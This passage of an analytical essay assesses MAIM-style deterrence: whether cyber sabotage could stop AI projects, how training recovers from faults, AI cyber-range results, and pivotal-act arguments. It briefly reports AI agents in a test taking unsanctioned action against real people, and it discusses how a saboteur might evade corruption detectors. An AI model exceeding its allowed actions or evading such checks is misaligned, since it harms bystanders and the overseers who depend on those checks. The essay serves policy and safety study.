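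In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to the continuing American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. By then that preemption had become open bombing, which is a better comparison than Stuxnet because Iran knew who was attacking and why. But by Lonergan's definition, deterrence has failed once force is used. Five months after the comparison, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

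### Other strategies and the governments' own views

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, compare a regime based on threats of sabotage with three other paths: an international halt to dangerous AI development, an American national project to get ahead, and light regulation much like today's. They rate the risks of each as follows.

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
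|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgments come from people who favor a halt and admit that it would be difficult to bring about. They rate losing control of AI as less likely under threats of sabotage than under light regulation, because development would be slower, but they rate war as more likely.

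Researchers at RAND have proposed strategies that don't depend on slowing a rival down. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Both countries would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and make their data centers and societies harder to disrupt. He accepts that the promises would mean little on their own because the two governments trust each other so little.

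Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient and to develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons. They say explicitly that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress, and a well-protected data center can still produce a superintelligence. The strategy therefore offers less than MAIM to anyone who mainly fears that the developers will lose control of one.

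In early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign that either the United States or China was thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. This counts against the claim that MAIM is already the default. Either government could have secret plans for sabotage, but such plans cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them. Mazarr thinks their views could change if a single clear threshold emerged on the way to superintelligence and forced either side to face the prospect of strategic defeat.

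## Would cyber sabotage stop an AI project, and what else could the capability do?

A government that adopted MAIM would need sabotage that works. Stuxnet's damage to centrifuges delayed Iran by only weeks. A large AI project is probably easier to break into than Natanz was, but it also recovers faster. AI is making attacks on computer networks cheaper. A government that could disable every rival's AI project could probably disable other things too.

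### Standard chips and changing code

Natanz was an unusual plant, and its layout stayed the same for years, so Stuxnet's developers could write code for cascades of 164 centrifuges and expect those cascades to still be there months later.

AI companies train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that a few manufacturers sell worldwide, and they use much of the same basic software. An attacker who finds a weakness in the chips or software may be able to use it against many projects. But hospitals, banks and the attacker's own companies may have the same weakness, so the attack would be harder to confine than Stuxnet's payload was.

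The training code, however, changes often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one job on 1,000 GPUs that engineers had to start 28 times in ten days because of faults and their own changes. Across ByteDance's language model training, engineers stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months to adjust code or data. Sabotage that depended on the details of the code might stop working within days.

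### How much an attacker would have to know

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. That is plausible because their staff work on connected computers, whereas the controllers at Natanz were isolated. The companies also publish a lot about how they work. For example, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges the networks in its training clusters and which parts fail most often.

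The attacker's aim determines how much more they need to know. Cutting the power to a data center takes little knowledge of AI, but making a model worse without anyone noticing takes a good idea of what its engineers expect to see. The developers of fast16, the malware that falsified nuclear weapon simulations, had this kind of knowledge, which Symantec calls "unusual in any era".

Even the engineers building a new AI model don't know exactly how good it should be. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage for the saboteur, since a disappointing model need not look suspicious. But the same uncertainty would make it hard for a government that had secretly degraded a rival's model to tell how much delay it had caused. It would have to decide whether to attack again without knowing.

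### Training through constant failures

AI training already involves far more breakdowns per machine than enrichment at Natanz did. Salpekar and colleagues report that a training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or 0.84 per server a year. An IR-1 centrifuge normally failed at most 0.1 times a year. The training job still spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training.

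This is possible because most interruptions destroy very little. Engineers regularly save a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, and after a failure they reload it and repeat the work done since. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites one study in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and another, with 256 GPUs, in which it resolved 73%. When a machine needs replacing, ByteDance has spares that have already passed their checks.

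Larger jobs fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. With the older method, in which every machine stops and restarts together, recovery takes up to 10 minutes and only 44% of the time is useful. Their new method divides the machines into groups and restarts only the group with the fault, which cuts recovery to 3 minutes and raises the useful share to 80%. The 18-minute estimate may be pessimistic, because the failure rate of the smaller job implies one failure about every 50 minutes at this scale if each server holds eight GPUs.

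If each failure stalls the job for $r$ minutes and failures come every $T$ minutes, the useful share of time is

$$e = 1 - \frac{r}{T}.$$

Suppose a saboteur doubled the number of failures, and the extra ones took no longer to fix than ordinary ones. The table shows how this would affect a training run that would otherwise take 90 days.

| Training job | Useful time now | Useful time with twice the failures | Delay to a 90-day run |
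|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 9,600 GPUs | 97% | 94% | 3 days |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 95–97% | 90–94% | 3–5 days |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs, new method | 83% by the formula | 67% | about 3 weeks |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs, older method | 44% | none | never finishes |

So doubling the failures would delay most of these projects by days or weeks. The last row is an exception because the next failure happens before the job has recovered from the previous one.

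In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) think AI could put many victims in that position. They argue that the effects of cyberattacks have usually been temporary because people had to find each target and prepare each attack. They propose comparing how fast attackers can strike with how fast victims can recover. If AI lets attackers strike again before the victim has recovered, even repairable damage becomes permanent in practice.

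The arithmetic supports them if the victim keeps running the same system. But Meta has already found a way to recover faster, and a company under constant attack could disconnect its cluster and look for the intruder. AI can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. Both lead authors work for AI security companies, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

### Moving the work elsewhere

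Like Iran's stock of enriched uranium, a half-trained model preserves the work of the machines that produced it, even after those machines are gone. The model is also much easier to copy. ByteDance spreads its backups so that no single failure can remove them all. An attacker who shut down a data center but missed one recent copy would leave the project with nearly all its progress.

A project that lost its cluster would still need another one to continue. Few clusters have 100,000 GPUs, so the company might have to use a smaller one and train more slowly. Meta already runs its largest jobs across several buildings, with each group of machines in one building, so losing a building should slow a job without ending it. But the buildings are close together and may share a power supply.

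After the sabotage of 2020, Iran began building a centrifuge hall inside a mountain. An AI company could not easily do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an underground data center can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a project on this scale could cost several hundred billion dollars. That leaves AI projects exposed to missiles and to attacks on their power supply. Such attacks could delay a project much longer than corrupting its software would, but they would clearly be deliberate.

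### Errors nobody notices

Computer chips sometimes produce a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. It is the closest ordinary equivalent to what fast16 did on purpose. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training Gemini.

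These errors take much longer to trace than ordinary failures. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, numerical problems of this kind caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion parameters suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. ByteDance needed over eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible for one such error.

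Researchers are developing ways to catch the errors automatically. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that some errors look like harmless noise while others do lasting damage to the model. In small models, repeating the latest training step whenever something looked wrong largely solved the problem. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71% of the faults its developers introduced into one small model and 63% in another. It caught only 41 to 43% of faults that affected ten values, but 78 to 86% of those that affected 100,000.

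These rates are probably too optimistic for sabotage, because they come from research on accidents. A saboteur would try to avoid the checks or falsify them, as Stuxnet falsified sensor readings. But many errors too small to notice may also be too small to matter. A saboteur needs errors that do serious harm and still escape notice, and nobody has published evidence on how hard it is to cause such errors in a large model.

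AI engineers are also probably more used to distrusting their machines than fast16's victims were in 2005. Meta runs identical calculations on different servers and compares the results. ByteDance's system can return to an earlier version of the code when a new one causes problems. Fast16's victims may have tried returning to an earlier version too, apparently without success.

The longest delay might come after a company discovers the tampering, because it could no longer trust any checkpoint saved since the intruder got in. If the break-in happened in the first week of a three-month run and the company noticed at the end, it might have to repeat nearly the whole run. Secret sabotage could therefore delay a project by months, far longer than the failures in the table would. But once the company knew about the attack, it would protect the next run better.

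### A hypothetical race with a four-month lead

Whether months are enough depends on how far ahead the rival is and how well later attacks work. Suppose a rival leads by four months. The first sabotage costs it two months, and each later one costs half as much as the last because the rival learns to protect itself. After $n$ attacks, the total delay in months is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots = 4\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right).$$

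The total delay stays below four months, so the rival is still about four days ahead after five attacks, and further attacks can never eliminate the lead. More generally, if the first attack delays the rival by $d$ months and each later attack causes a fraction $k$ of the previous delay, the total delay approaches $d/(1-k)$. The attacker can overtake the rival only if this limit is larger than the lead.

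All the numbers in the table are hypothetical. Each row changes one assumption in the original example.

| Change to the example | Limit on the total delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | The rival always stays slightly ahead |
| The first attack costs one month | 2 months | The rival keeps a two-month lead |
| Each later attack costs 60% of the last | 5 months | The fourth attack puts the attacker ahead |
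| The rival never learns | None | The second attack uses up the lead |
| The rival leads by three months | 4 months | The second attack uses up the lead |
| Half the attacks fail, but the rival learns from those too | 2 months on average | The rival keeps two months on average |
| The lead grows by half a month between attacks | 4 months | The lead falls to 1.5 months, then grows again |

The last row matters most for superintelligence. If the leading project's AI systems have begun to speed up its research, its lead grows while the attacker prepares the next operation. The attacker then has to start early, when it is least clear that the project is dangerous.

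The example also assumes that the rival doesn't retaliate. If it did, and delayed the attacker equally, the gap between them would stay the same and both projects would finish later. A government that wanted to win would have failed, but one that mainly feared losing control of AI might be satisfied if somebody used the extra time to make the systems safer or to negotiate.

Catching up also doesn't stop the rival, which still finishes its project four months late. To stop the project for good, the attacks would have to delay it, on average, by at least as much time as passes between them, and keep doing so for years.

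Iran's experience supports the assumption that victims learn, but only about the method used against them. Stuxnet became much less useful once researchers discovered it. The 2021 explosion at Natanz still caused a longer delay, because the attackers had switched from code to bombs. An attacker may be able to keep the delays from shrinking by changing methods, but the new methods are likely to be more violent.

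### What AI does to the cost of an attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out complete attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

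A second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to Stuxnet. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed on it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its ability to attack the industrial equipment wasn't tested. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts. The newer version also raised the score on "The Last Ones" to six out of ten.

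The attempts are cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 with either of two earlier Anthropic models, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished "The Last Ones", so these are the costs of failed attempts. But even if an attempt with Mythos Preview cost $850, ten times as much as one with the earlier Anthropic models, each success would cost on average about $1,400 on "The Last Ones" and $2,800 on "Cooling Tower".

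Stuxnet probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing it with AISI's tests is misleading because the tests leave out most of what made Stuxnet expensive. In the tests, the model starts with access to a small network that has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Stuxnet's developers had to pay for spies, testing and concealment. If hacking and programming made up half the total cost and AI made them free, the operation would still cost half as much as before.

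AI would probably reduce the cost of attacking AI companies more than the cost of attacking a plant like Natanz, because more of the work can be done over a network. It also lets a government attempt many operations at the same time without hiring more specialists. MAIM would require this, because many laboratories are developing advanced models. These savings won't be limited to a few governments. AISI found that the best models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

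Automated attacks may be hard to keep on target. In 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Stuxnet's developers fixed its target in advance, so its payload did nothing on the outside computers it reached. An AI agent that chooses its own steps has no such limit, so its operators must rely on it to follow instructions or use other controls to stop it.

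### From sabotage to domination

If these problems were solved and one government could easily disable every rival's AI project while protecting its own, it would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom, define this as enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination". They list misuse of such an advantage as a catastrophic risk even if the AI does exactly what its owners want.

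Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM to prevent this outcome. But one of the "superweapons" they worry about is a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, and they also advise states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects. These capabilities overlap, since their examples of such attacks include disrupting cooling systems and nearby power plants. A government that can reliably cut power to any data center can probably cut power to a city.

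MAIM is supposed to limit the danger by keeping everyone vulnerable, but that protection disappears if only one side can carry out the threat. What the attacker does with its own project would be one sign of its intentions. A government that disables its rivals' projects and continues its own work on superintelligence is trying to win the race, whatever reasons it gives. If it also stopped its own work, it would be giving up the chance to build superintelligence first.

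### The case for a pivotal act

Some people concerned about AI have argued that one actor may have to perform a "pivotal act", a single step that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this case in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*.

He argues that a careful team would not make the world safe just by building a safe AI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and the methods keep spreading, so less careful teams will soon be able to build a dangerous one. The first team therefore has to use its AI to stop them while it still has the lead. His usual example is destroying all the GPUs in the world. He says he would not recommend this, and uses it to show how much power such an act would take. He also believes that any AI powerful enough to stop the other teams would be unsafe unless its builders had solved the alignment problem, the problem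 of making AI do what people intend.

By this standard, sabotage like Stuxnet is not a pivotal act, because it delays one project and does not prevent the next. Even disabling every large AI project on the same day would not be enough if the companies could rebuild. The attacker would have to keep monitoring the world's computers for new projects and disable those too, for as long as people knew how to build them.

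The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to such plans in another 2022 essay. He argued that a team planning to shut down all other projects by force, even without violence, does harm long before it acts. Outsiders who learn of the plan have good reason to see the team as a threat, so they become less willing to cooperate with it and may race to get ahead. The plan can also damage trust within the team.

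Critch also objects to the reasoning behind the plan. Even if the world needs a decisive change, that doesn't mean one team has to impose it, because many institutions could bring it about together. For example, developers could show governments how dangerous their systems are, and governments could then control the hardware. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky can reply that governments may act too slowly. That worry is serious, but it doesn't answer Critch's point that the plan itself makes other projects more dangerous.

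### Whether the power could be limited to AI

Technical limits like those that confined Stuxnet's damage would do little to contain a tool for disabling any AI project, because the tool would have to work on common chips, networks and power systems. The owner's promise to attack nothing else would be hard to check, particularly if the tool had to stay secret to work.

Shared control might help more. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down AI projects together. If each state needed the others' consent, none could use the switches to get ahead. But the states would have to agree to install them on their own projects, and governments that trusted each other that much might not need to threaten sabotage.

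There is some historical evidence of restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, although it had the only nuclear weapons until 1949 and far more than any other country for years afterwards. But its leaders had to fear a major war in Europe or Asia, and a government with a decisive strategic advantage would have less to fear.

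As far as anyone knows, the United States and Israel limited Stuxnet's destructive effects to the centrifuges, though they could have written a payload that damaged other plants. But their later cyber operations against Iran went beyond counterproliferation, and included preparations to attack the country's power grid under Nitro Zeus and the hacking that helped locate its supreme leader in 2026.

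Stuxnet probably did little to cause this expansion. Both countries had large intelligence services and other reasons to break into Iranian networks, and no one has shown that they reused Stuxnet's payload. The case does show that access to a rival's networks has many uses, and that a government's aims can change a great deal in fifteen years.

The Stuxnet case provides much less evidence about domination. Neither attacker could disable all its rivals, and their operations against Iran did not weaken Russia or China. Both were already far stronger than Iran before they attacked Natanz, so their superiority did not come from sabotage. Their behavior towards one weaker country does not show what either would do if no other country could resist.
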